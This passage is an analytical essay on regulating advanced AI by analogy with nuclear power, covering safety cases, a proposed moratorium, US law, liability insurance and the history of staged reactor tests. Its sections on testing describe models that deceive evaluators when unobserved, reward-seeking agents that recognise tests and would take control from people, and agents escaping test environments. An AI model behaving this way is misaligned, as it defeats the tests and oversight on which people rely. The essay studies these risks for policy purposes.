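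Advocates of approval in advance take the idea partly from nuclear power. In the US, developers must show that they expect a reactor design to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The US regulator also wants the risk of death from reactor accidents to stay below 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face. If those other risks killed 40 of every 100,000 people a year, the limit for reactor accidents would be one death a year per 2.5 million people. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil misstate this relative limit as a requirement that a reactor have less than a 0.1% chance of raising cancer risks nearby.

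Unlike the figure for core damage, the proposed AI limits don't specify a time period. A regulator would have to choose between one chance in 100,000 per year and one in 100,000 per model, which are different standards. It would be very hard to show by testing alone that a model meets either one. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 attempts, testers need about 300,000 attempts without a failure, and those attempts have to resemble how people will use the model.

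For this reason Wasil and colleagues want evidence about a model's internal workings and training as well as its behaviour. In one test they propose, some models follow instructions sincerely, while others have learned to disregard them when they infer that nobody is paying attention. Developers see only cases in which both kinds behave identically, and must identify the deceptive models from their internal workings. As of 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research into the detailed workings of models that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case. They also want regulators to examine a company's security, safety culture and emergency plans, which might include a way for the government to halt a dangerous experiment.

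Perhaps nobody could meet the standard for the most advanced models. *Taking control* admits that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes Geoffrey Irving, research director at the UK AI Safety Institute, who wrote that full safety cases were not yet possible for models significantly more advanced than those of the time. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends requiring a safety case at each of a series of thresholds, but concedes that developers may be unable to produce a watertight one before they train a very advanced model. If so, a regulator who applied the rule strictly would be banning such models until the science improved.

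A regulator who applied advance approval loosely might get only paperwork. Anthropic's policy in 2025 promised an affirmative case that the company had reduced certain risks "to acceptable levels". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the policy did not define an acceptable level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests, more hopefully, that explicit limits could encourage developers to release models in phases and compete to make the best safety case. But it also recommends that governments build the capacity to check what companies tell them.

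### Agents that would pass any test

For some AI systems, more testing might not help at all. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, consider long-term planning agents, which are programs designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program receives a numerical reward for good results and learns to act in ways that bring more of it. The argument, filled out with Cohen's later explanation of it, has five premises:

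1. Developers build an agent that plans over long periods far better than people do and acts to maximise its reward.
2. People can withhold the reward, so the agent has an incentive to take control away from them.
3. The agent is capable enough to succeed if it gets the opportunity.
4. The agent can recognise a test, and can work out that people will release it only if it behaves well.
5. Testers cannot safely give the agent a real opportunity to take control, because it might succeed.

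If all five hold, dangerous and harmless agents would both pass the test. Suppose harmless agents always pass, and a regulator puts the chance that an agent is dangerous at 20%. If dangerous agents pass only one time in ten, a pass reduces that chance to about 2.4%. If they always pass, the chance stays at 20% however many times the regulator repeats the test. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

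In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, Cohen said that testers might trick agents into attempting a fake escape, and that this could work for years and produce hundreds of papers, then fail with the first agent that detected the trick. This is a serious objection to relying on staged trials. Success at one stage normally gives some reason for confidence in the next, but these successes would come only from agents too weak to recognise the test.

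Later evidence mainly concerns the premises about what AI systems can do. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues already cited signs that AI systems could sometimes recognise tests. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, predicted that agents would soon acquire sophisticated planning abilities, and they largely have. In 2026, agents broke out of test environments, which also makes it harder to assume that testers can contain the systems they test.

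This evidence does not show that agents have the motive assumed in the second premise. An agent might break out of a test because doing so helps with its task, without trying to control its own reward. Cohen said in the interview that his work identifies a dangerous category of agents and does not address which agents developers are likely to build. He described the chatbots of the time as fairly weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text. He would exempt pure imitators from the ban. The argument therefore becomes more relevant as developers rely more on reinforcement learning over long tasks.

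It also leaves developers two options. If they could reliably read a model's aims from its internal workings, they would not have to rely on its behaviour. They could also build agents without the long-term incentive. Cohen has proposed an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and pursues only the reward it receives during that session. Pressing the button to open the door ends the session, so the agent gains no reward from affecting the world outside. Cohen thinks developers could build this, though it would be inconvenient for many commercial uses. A safety case for such an agent would rest on its design rather than on its good behaviour in tests.

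Without such a solution, Cohen would set the boundary with lists of dangerous capabilities and estimates of the computing power needed to produce them. He accepts that this would stop some harmless systems, and wants governments to relax the rules as researchers learn to tell safe agents from dangerous ones.

### The case for a moratorium

Some advocates of a halt would keep it in place even if researchers solved the testing problem. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls on governments to "close the gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the highest human level. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that people could not control such a system once it far exceeded them in speed and sophistication. He also thinks companies and countries are racing to build it because they believe it will give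 them power, when it is more likely to take power from them.

Even AI that reliably did what its owners wanted could concentrate power in a few companies, replace most intellectual work, and lead rival states to war over a decisive advantage. A developer couldn't rule out any of these outcomes in a laboratory. Aguirre's case for a halt therefore rests partly on a judgement about what kind of society people want, which supporters of evidence-based policy can't fairly ask him to settle with an experiment.

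Aguirre would begin by accounting for the computing power used to train and run AI. Governments would then cap both uses through law and security features built into the chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. They would also have to provide extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before developing the most dangerous systems. Aguirre considers all this enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

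He would still allow what he calls Tool AI, which can be very powerful but must not combine all three properties. A program that only designs drugs would qualify. This partly answers Sunstein's objection, because a halt that spares most medical and scientific tools would sacrifice far fewer benefits than a halt on all AI. But some benefits would still be lost, inspections could reveal companies' and governments' secrets, and a country that refused to join might pull ahead.

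It is also unclear when the halt would end. Aguirre would permit more powerful systems once humanity has the scientific understanding and the institutions to build them safely and has decided together to go ahead. It is hard to say what would count as a decision by all of humanity, and a government that disliked the technology could always say it was too soon. Cohen's ban has a clearer end, since it would last until there is a valid way to verify that an agent is safe. The halt that biologists began in 1974 was much narrower, covering only some recombinant DNA experiments.

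### Whether US law would allow it

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine whether approval rules would survive in US courts. They favour such rules, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. They think that approval rules can be lawful but that no existing agency has the power to impose them. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required agencies to have clear authority from Congress for rules of great economic or political importance, so Congress would have to pass a new law.

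Writing the agency's rules would then be slow. A White House office can take up to 90 days to review a significant rule before publication. The public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and reviewing the final version can take another 90 days. Separate approval of the forms companies must fill out can add more than 200 days, and the agency may need it again whenever its safety requirements change. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this process. That would help the agency keep up with developers, but it would also remove some of the public's chances to object, which would make Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about power based on conjecture more serious.

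Free speech is the other main obstacle. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write partly for one another to read, but probably not a model's weights, which only a machine can use. If courts did treat a model as speech, an approval scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to appeal in court. The government would also have to justify any refusal, whereas affirmative safety makes the developer justify approval. Courts could waive these conditions if they found the rules neutral about the content of speech, but many safety tests examine the text a model produces.

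A moratorium would be riskier still, because it would look more like an outright ban on speech. To defend such a ban, the government must normally show that the speech would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how to make a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for silencing people because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

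Rules against AI help with biological weapons would be easier to defend. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped a charity from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without requiring the government to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think that some courts would accept this reasoning for biological weapons but find loss of control over AI too abstract. If they are right, prior approval would be easier to defend in court for hazards that people already understand fairly well than for those that most worry supporters of precaution.

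## The case for oversight that does not depend on naming the risk

Neither the concrete, the software nor the fuel in a nuclear plant could cause a nuclear catastrophe alone, but engineers assess each one individually because small faults can combine into a large one. In her TIME essay *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that people who compare AI to nuclear power should accept this part of the comparison too. As an example from outside the nuclear industry, she cites the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which she traces to a tiny software bug.

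Khlaaf wants regulators to deal with existing AI systems and the harm they already do, such as discrimination by algorithms and cheaper disinformation and cyberattacks. If developers can't trace and control these failures, she sees no reason to think they could control larger ones. She complains that OpenAI's founders wanted a regulator to concentrate on existential risk, while Altman called the EU AI Act "over-regulating".

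Her argument works best when the same weakness could cause both small and large harms. If users can talk a chatbot out of its safeguards, they could use the same method to get insults or help with a pathogen. The argument is weaker for a biased hiring program, because a developer could correct the bias without learning anything about whether a more advanced model would escape human control.

AI is also difficult to treat as a set of components. Engineers can test a pump because somebody has specified what it should do, but a trained neural network has no parts of that kind. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn’t law*, argue that nobody can directly analyse such systems or audit them against regulations, because their behaviour emerges from training rather than design. Khlaaf answers that AI systems also contain ordinary hardware, software and data, for which nuclear-grade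 methods already exist. Those methods could help secure a test environment or protect a model's weights from theft, but they would reveal much less about the model's behaviour.

### Duties on the organisation

A regulator can inspect the company that makes a product even if it can't inspect the product part by part. Judge and colleagues would keep the traditional expert agency, which they think has succeeded in aviation and nuclear power. They expect effective AI governance to need consolidated authority, licences, mandatory disclosure about training data and models, and the power to intervene quickly. An agency with these powers could act on a problem that nobody had named in advance. They also want formal verification, mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, but today's opaque models are poor candidates for it.

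Khlaaf notes that nuclear operators' licences already require them to reduce risks from any source as far as is "reasonably practicable". An equivalent duty for an AI company might require it to make a named executive responsible for safety, record near misses, and show that managers act on employees' warnings. Inspectors could check all of this without a particular hazard in mind. However, a company could keep thorough records and still fail to record what matters for safety.

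*AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Bhardwaj, October 2026) argues that AI companies should not wait for governments to act. Bhardwaj calls the companies hostages of one another, because one firm's recklessness can push the others to follow, and recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint. US nuclear operators regulate themselves through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs.

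Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for an AI insurance company, attributes this success to peer pressure, a shared dependence on public trust and the constant threat of government action. US electric utilities mostly served separate territories, so one could help another run its reactor better without losing business. AI companies also share a reputation, but they compete for customers, and a company that shares its safety methods may help a rival overtake it.

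### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Governments can also let companies choose their own precautions and hold them strictly liable for any harm they cause, even if they weren't careless. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that the law should treat developing frontier AI like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite.

Under strict liability, no regulator has to foresee the accident, but the company has to be able to pay for it, which is the reason for compulsory insurance. Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments to a California policy group, warned that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause.

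The United States has combined the two for nuclear power since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Insurers had been unwilling to cover nuclear plants, and utilities had been reluctant to build them without cover. Under the Act, reactor owners take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public. After a severe release of radioactivity they must also give up most of their legal defences, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains. The money for victims comes in layers:

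| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 participating reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

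The owner of a site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million for the first layer in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident that exhausts the first. All of them then contribute, including those whose reactors had no accident, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run theirs. But the law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims might wait more than six years for the full amount.

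The first layer has worked well. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and they eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No US accident has yet reached the second layer. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar accident at three US reactors would be $47.8 billion.

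### Trout's version for AI

Trout would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be capped and exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer. Insurance would be compulsory, mainly because a company has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond what it can pay, and because the company leading the AI race may well be the one that most underestimates the danger. Premiums would make developers pay now for the risk of a disaster they might otherwise ignore.

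*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares two ways of designing an insurance requirement. A broad, shallow requirement might make many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover against all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and set prices mostly from claims as they came in.

Trout prefers to require insurance only from the few leading developers, but to set the cover at $2 billion or more for specified catastrophes. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that few would offer much more than $500 million. Either the developers would therefore have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government would force insurers to pool their money. The mutual or pool would have enough at stake to study how disasters might happen and insist on safeguards, much as nuclear insurers do when they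 send engineers to inspect plants.

This scheme still requires naming some risks, because the law would have to list the catastrophes that insurers must cover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". But naming a type of damage, such as the collapse of a power grid, is much easier than working out how an AI model might cause it.

### Pricing an accident that has never happened

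The best evidence that insurers could price such risks comes from nuclear reactors. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers seemed to expect serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government-commissioned report had put the figure at once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

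The insurers' apparent accuracy is impressive, but foresight may not explain it. The 1981 study appeared two years after Three Mile Island, although Trout dates the insurers' accuracy to the 1970s. Insurers also charge extra when they are uncertain, so their high prices may reflect caution more than insight. Premiums raised out of caution might be enough to slow a reckless company, but the company can't learn from them which safeguards would reduce the risk.

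Trout's wider review finds that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have thought of but fail badly on those they haven't. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 without serious trouble, while business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then refused to cover terrorism.

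This weakens the case for using insurance to protect against dangers nobody has named. Trout replies that governments also failed to foresee these events, and suggests requiring insurers to search systematically for new threats.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would do much even about dangers they recognise. In cyber insurance, firms kept many attacks secret, and insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details. Premiums depended mainly on a customer's revenue or industry, so customers with better security got little discount. The lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes avoided recording which safeguards had been in place, in case the record helped someone sue.

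In reply, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) points out that testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which they can't do with a nuclear plant. Trout adds that even crude premiums would discourage excessive growth, since they rise with the scale of a company's activity. But this second point concedes much of the objection, because a premium based on scale rewards a company for doing less and gives it no reason to do the same work more carefully.

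Insurers were retreating from AI in 2026. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Specialist AI policies capped payouts at $25 million to $50 million, and OpenAI could reportedly get only about $300 million of cover. CSIS also cites the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who consider such worries exaggerated and expect a market to develop as one did for cyberattacks.

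CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop modelled on Price-Anderson, but to collect data on AI incidents first so that it can set sensible terms. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, sponsored the report.

### Whether a cap subsidises risk

Critics of Price-Anderson call its liability cap an unjustified subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Trout answers that bankruptcy limits what any company can pay, so a high cap combined with compulsory insurance can make a company bear more of the cost than it otherwise would.

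Both claims can be true. Suppose an AI developer has $50 billion in assets and each year runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The average harm is $500 million a year. Without insurance, the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its average loss is $50 million a year. If the law caps liability at $200 billion and requires the developer to insure the full amount, a fair premium would be $200 million a year. The developer would have four times as much financial reason to reduce the risk, but the public would still bear an average of $300 million a year.

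The $200 billion figure comes from Trout, who doubts that a much higher cap would make companies more careful. But the improvement depends on insurance up to the cap, and $2 billion of cover would hardly change what this developer could pay, so the insurer's inspections would matter more than its payout.

A second layer of cover, shared across the industry, could supply more money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sketches one for AI. By CSIS's account, the proposal would combine about $500 million of private cover with an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The nuclear pool spreads its cost over 95 reactors, but if five AI developers split a $25 billion pool equally, each would owe $5 billion, and they would have to pay when the disaster had probably hurt all their businesses.

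No insurance could compensate anyone for human extinction. For risks too large to insure, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run and base the fee on a survey of experts. Respondents would earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, which is meant to reward honesty.

The government's old fees for nuclear plants were based on maximum power output, so running a plant more safely did not lower the owner's fee. Trout's fee would fall as the estimated risk fell, but it would depend on the kind of expert guesses that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable to justify restrictions. A mistaken fee would do less damage than a mistaken ban, since a company could pay it and keep operating.

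### Broad duties and harmless uses

The main objection to broad oversight is that its duties are vague and burden people who pose little danger. A start-up whose program sorts holiday photographs can't easily know what precautions are "reasonably practicable" until a regulator or court decides. Until then, its lawyers will probably recommend more paperwork. Khlaaf herself opposes a general licensing scheme for AI. AI systems use ordinary hardware and software, so she thinks such a scheme would restrict much of computing and reserve its basic tools for a privileged few.

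Strict liability may leave customers worse off even if products become safer. Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many injured people already have health insurance. If companies must insure against the same injuries, their customers pay for the additional cover through higher prices.

Supporters can reply that duties should grow with the harm an activity could do. Price-Anderson already works this way. Operators of reactors below 100 megawatts don't contribute to the second layer, and their primary cover ranges from $4.5 million to $74 million, depending on the reactor's capacity and how many people live nearby. Trout's narrow requirement would not apply to the photograph sorter. It would also avoid most of the duplication that worries Geistfeld, because routine injuries would stay under existing law.

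Scaling oversight requires someone to judge in advance how much harm an activity could do. A reactor's power and the local population are reasonable guides, since they affect how much radioactive material could escape and how many people it could reach. Computing power and revenue are rougher guides for AI. A small model that controls a hospital's drug pumps could kill more people than a large one that writes advertisements. But a regulator can see that letting a model control the pumps is dangerous without knowing how the model would fail.

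## Can dangerous trials be staged safely? The record of nuclear reactors

In the early 1950s, nobody could reliably calculate what a nuclear reactor would do if its power suddenly surged. Inside a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, releasing heat and more neutrons, which split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them slows this chain reaction and withdrawing them speeds it up. If the power rises faster than the coolant can carry the heat away, the fuel may melt and release radioactive material. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst* (2024), scientists at the time did not know whether a rising temperature would strengthen or weaken the reaction.

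The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) looked for answers in stages. It began with small experimental reactors at a testing station in the Idaho desert. In January 1955 it invited power companies to build demonstration plants, offering to pay part of the research costs and lend the fuel. Large commercial plants followed in the 1960s. Most of the trouble arose because these stages overlapped a good deal.

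### BORAX-I and SPERT

Engineers generally kept the water in a reactor under pressure so that it would not boil, because they expected steam bubbles to make the reaction erratic. Samuel Untermyer, a scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, suspected that boiling would instead shut the reactor down without help from machinery or operators. Water slows neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium, and steam slows fewer of them because it is much less dense.

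Untermyer built a reactor called BORAX-I to find out. It sat in an open tank ten feet across, with earth heaped around it, and the team controlled it from a nearby trailer. Over fourteen months they ran more than 200 experiments, pulling out a control rod to start a surge and raising the power from one series to the next. Water sometimes shot 150 feet above the tank. Every time, the reaction stopped before the fuel plates were hot enough to melt.

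Then the team deliberately destroyed the reactor to show that even this design had limits. They calculated how much radioactivity might escape, postponed the test for a day because the wind was wrong, and had police ready to close the highway. On 22 July 1954 they ejected a control rod as forcefully as they could. BORAX-I exploded with the force of three or four sticks of dynamite and threw debris more than 100 feet into the air.

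The surge released about as much energy as expected from the milder tests, but the damage surprised Walter Zinn, who ran Argonne. He saw a black column full of wreckage instead of the usual silvery cloud of steam. The damage had increased abruptly somewhere between the surges that BORAX-I survived and the one that destroyed it, and 200 safe runs had not shown where. This is a weakness of staged trials, since success at one stage is little evidence of safety at the next if a threshold lies between them. Distance still protected the public. The radioactive cloud drifted back over the testing station, too dilute to be dangerous, and Argonne buried most of the remains and built the next reactor nearby.

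The AEC wanted to put small reactors on university campuses, and a second programme, SPERT, tested how strong a power surge such reactors could withstand if a student made a mistake. From 1955, engineers at the Idaho station pushed a series of reactors far beyond their normal limits. In the milder tests, the power took about eight thousandths of a second or longer to grow by a factor of 2.7, and the fuel plates warped slightly at worst. In the last BORAX-I test, the power had grown by the same factor in 2.6 thousandths of a second. The engineers tested surges between these two rates, and in November 1962 they destroyed the first SPERT core. They sent their reports to the AEC and its outside safety advisers, who were responsible for setting licensing requirements for campus reactors and for commercial water-cooled reactors.

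One Idaho experiment accidentally melted part of a reactor core but revealed a flaw in its design. The station's first reactor, EBR-I, was a fast breeder, which uses fast neutrons and turns ordinary uranium into plutonium usable as fuel. Under some conditions its reaction seemed to strengthen as it heated up, and Zinn wanted to know why. On 29 November 1955 his team shut off the coolant and disconnected the automatic shutdown. When it was time to stop the reaction, an assistant misunderstood an instruction and used a slow control rod instead of a fast one. The mistake delayed the shutdown by two seconds, and about half of the football-sized core melted. Engineers examined the core and found that the heat had bent the fuel rods and pushed the uranium closer together. Later cores had spacers to hold the rods in place. The AEC decided not to tell the public, which found out through a leak the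 following April.

### The SL-1 accident

On 3 January 1961, SL-1, a small experimental Army reactor at the Idaho station, exploded and killed its three operators. It is the only known fatal reactor accident in the United States, according to a summary of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident Briefing Report*. The direct cause was the improper withdrawal of the central control rod. In four thousandths of a second, the reactor released enough heat to flash the water around the fuel into steam.

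Nobody had planned a dangerous experiment at SL-1 that day. Investigators could not establish why the rod moved. It may have stuck and then suddenly come free as someone pulled, or one of the men may have withdrawn it on purpose. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024) describes the organisational faults that investigators readily found. The contractor had let the reactor deteriorate and kept running it, and the AEC had never made clear which of its offices was responsible for continuing safety inspections. A union also complained that the AEC had let SL-1 run even though its control rods were sticking.

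The design was also at fault, because moving a single rod could start a chain reaction. Engineers could have seen that from the plans. After the accident, the AEC ruled out such designs, questioned the owners of all 47 licensed reactors in the country about their control equipment and shutdown procedures, and tightened some of their licences. At the Idaho station, two-page procedures grew into thick books, and some reactors stayed shut for two years.

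About 80 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, which the AEC considered insignificant in a remote desert. Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers, said that near a city the accident would have exposed thousands of people to too much radiation. Others replied that most of the radioactivity had stayed inside the building, even though it was not designed as a containment structure. That was somewhat reassuring about small reactors, but the reactor Reuther was trying to stop from opening near Detroit was 300 times larger. The remote location also did not protect the three operators, or the 22 rescuers and other responders who received significant doses of radiation. Even when a remote site protects the public, the safety of the staff depends on how well the experiment is managed.

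### A permit to build and a licence to run

A 1946 law made atomic energy a government monopoly, mainly to protect military secrets, so private companies could not own reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private ownership, but companies needed approval from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) before building a reactor and again before operating it.

A company first applied for a construction permit, describing the site, the design, the safety features and how it would operate the plant. The AEC's staff reviewed the application, as did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. The commissioners could grant the permit before the design was final if they had "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of that general type could run at that site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". After building the plant, the company needed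 an operating licence before it could load fuel. To grant one, the AEC had to find that the finished reactor would give the public "adequate protection".

According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written for the NRC, the AEC allowed construction to start with safety questions open because reactor designs varied too much for universal standards and it had to judge each case separately. Officials knew that people could reasonably object, but saw no other way to develop nuclear power quickly. Regulators still use the two steps. In 2024 Kairos Power and Abilene Christian University received construction permits for test and research reactors, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

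### Fermi 1

The first serious test of the system was a fast breeder reactor called Fermi 1. In January 1956, less than six weeks after the EBR-I meltdown, a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build it at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit and 30 from Toledo. It would be far more complex than the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications, and engineers had much less experience with fast breeders.

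The AEC's outside advisers reported that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. They doubted the company could answer their questions on its schedule, and urged the AEC to do more experiments with fast breeders. The AEC's own staff were more optimistic because the company had promised to run tests. In August 1956 the commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, adding the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said waiting might delay a very important programme.

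While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The AEC also refused to give the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. In 1957 Congress responded by requiring public hearings on every reactor application and publication of the advisers' reports. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because their sponsor had attached them to the Price-Anderson insurance bill, which the agency badly wanted.

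Three labour unions challenged the permit and won in a federal appeals court, which held that the AEC had to be as sure of safety before allowing construction as before allowing operation. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that engineers might solve existing problems while building the plant. The company was building at its own risk, and the AEC could not consider how much the company had spent when deciding on a licence. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

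Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, did not believe this would work in practice. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency would want to be responsible for a useless plant.

Fermi 1 went into operation and suffered a partial meltdown on 5 October 1966. Douglas later noted, in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, that the reactor had never returned to regular operation. The AEC had let a company build an advanced reactor near two cities while the agency's advisers were asking for more experiments. In a properly staged programme, the experiments would have come first. The accident does not prove that the advisers were right, because they had said that the evidence was thin, not that the fuel would melt. Nor does it prove that the money already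 spent influenced the AEC's later decisions.

### Large plants before large tests

Water-cooled reactors skipped a stage as well. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price. It expected to lose money on the plant but hoped to attract other customers, and it did. By the time Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Manufacturers had designed those plants when operating experience went up to only about 200 megawatts, an approach they called "design by extrapolation". Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%.

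The larger reactors brought a danger that BORAX-I and SPERT had not addressed. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel and can melt it. Engineers were confident that the containment building of a small plant would hold in the melted fuel. In 1967 a task force told the AEC that it could no longer count on this in a large plant. Public safety therefore depended on emergency systems that would pump water into the core, and nobody had tested them in a realistic accident.

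The AEC had planned such a test at the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) reactor in Idaho. Engineers meant to break a coolant pipe, withhold the emergency water and watch the core melt, probably in the winter of 1968. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024) describes how the project stalled. Manufacturers switched to a different metal for the casing around the fuel, so the engineers had to redesign the reactor. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the AEC, then stopped the work to impose stricter quality standards. He also thought it wasteful to study the details of an accident that good engineering would prevent. The AEC moved money from LOFT to fast breeder reactors, and the regulators, who needed the results, had no research budget.

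Meanwhile, engineers ran smaller "semiscale" tests to help design LOFT. They heated a simulated core electrically, let the water escape and then injected emergency coolant. The core was nine inches long, compared with 144 in a power plant. In the tests between November 1970 and March 1971, steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The calculations that the AEC used to judge emergency cooling had not predicted this.

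People disagreed about how much a nine-inch core could show. Walker and Wellock agree with the sceptics that the model differed from a real reactor in size, design and the channels that carried the water. They add that the unexpected result still cast doubt on the calculations, which were all regulators had for the large plants. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that supervised it. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that limited how much heat a reactor could produce, which would force some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, called the rules "operationally vague and meaningless", and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had similar doubts. Public hearings took up 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rules made a few small but important changes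 to the interim ones.

LOFT ran its first nuclear test in December 1978, ten years late. Time reported that the fuel reached 516°C, far below the melting point of its casing, and soon cooled. Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the test meaningless because LOFT had less than 2% of the output of a typical plant. A LOFT scientist replied that nobody needs to crash 747s into buildings to test their safety.

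Engineers later simulated many kinds of accident at LOFT, and in 1985 they deliberately melted some of its fuel. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) reports that in the large-break tests the core heated up much less than engineers had expected, and that emergency cooling worked even when the team had partly disabled it. Only a small part of the emergency water bypassed the core. In most conditions, the water rushing out of the break also cooled the fuel early in the accident, an effect that computer programs of the time could not calculate accurately.

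The calculations had been too optimistic for the semiscale model and too pessimistic for LOFT, and the larger experiment mostly removed the fear that the smaller one had raised. Nobody could have known that in 1971, and the AEC was right to tighten its rules given the evidence it had. It would have had better evidence if it had finished LOFT before licensing large plants. But LOFT's early tests would still have covered only the accident that engineers had in mind, the sudden break of a large pipe, whereas the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, less than four months after LOFT's first nuclear test, began with a stuck valve.

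### Why Congress split the AEC

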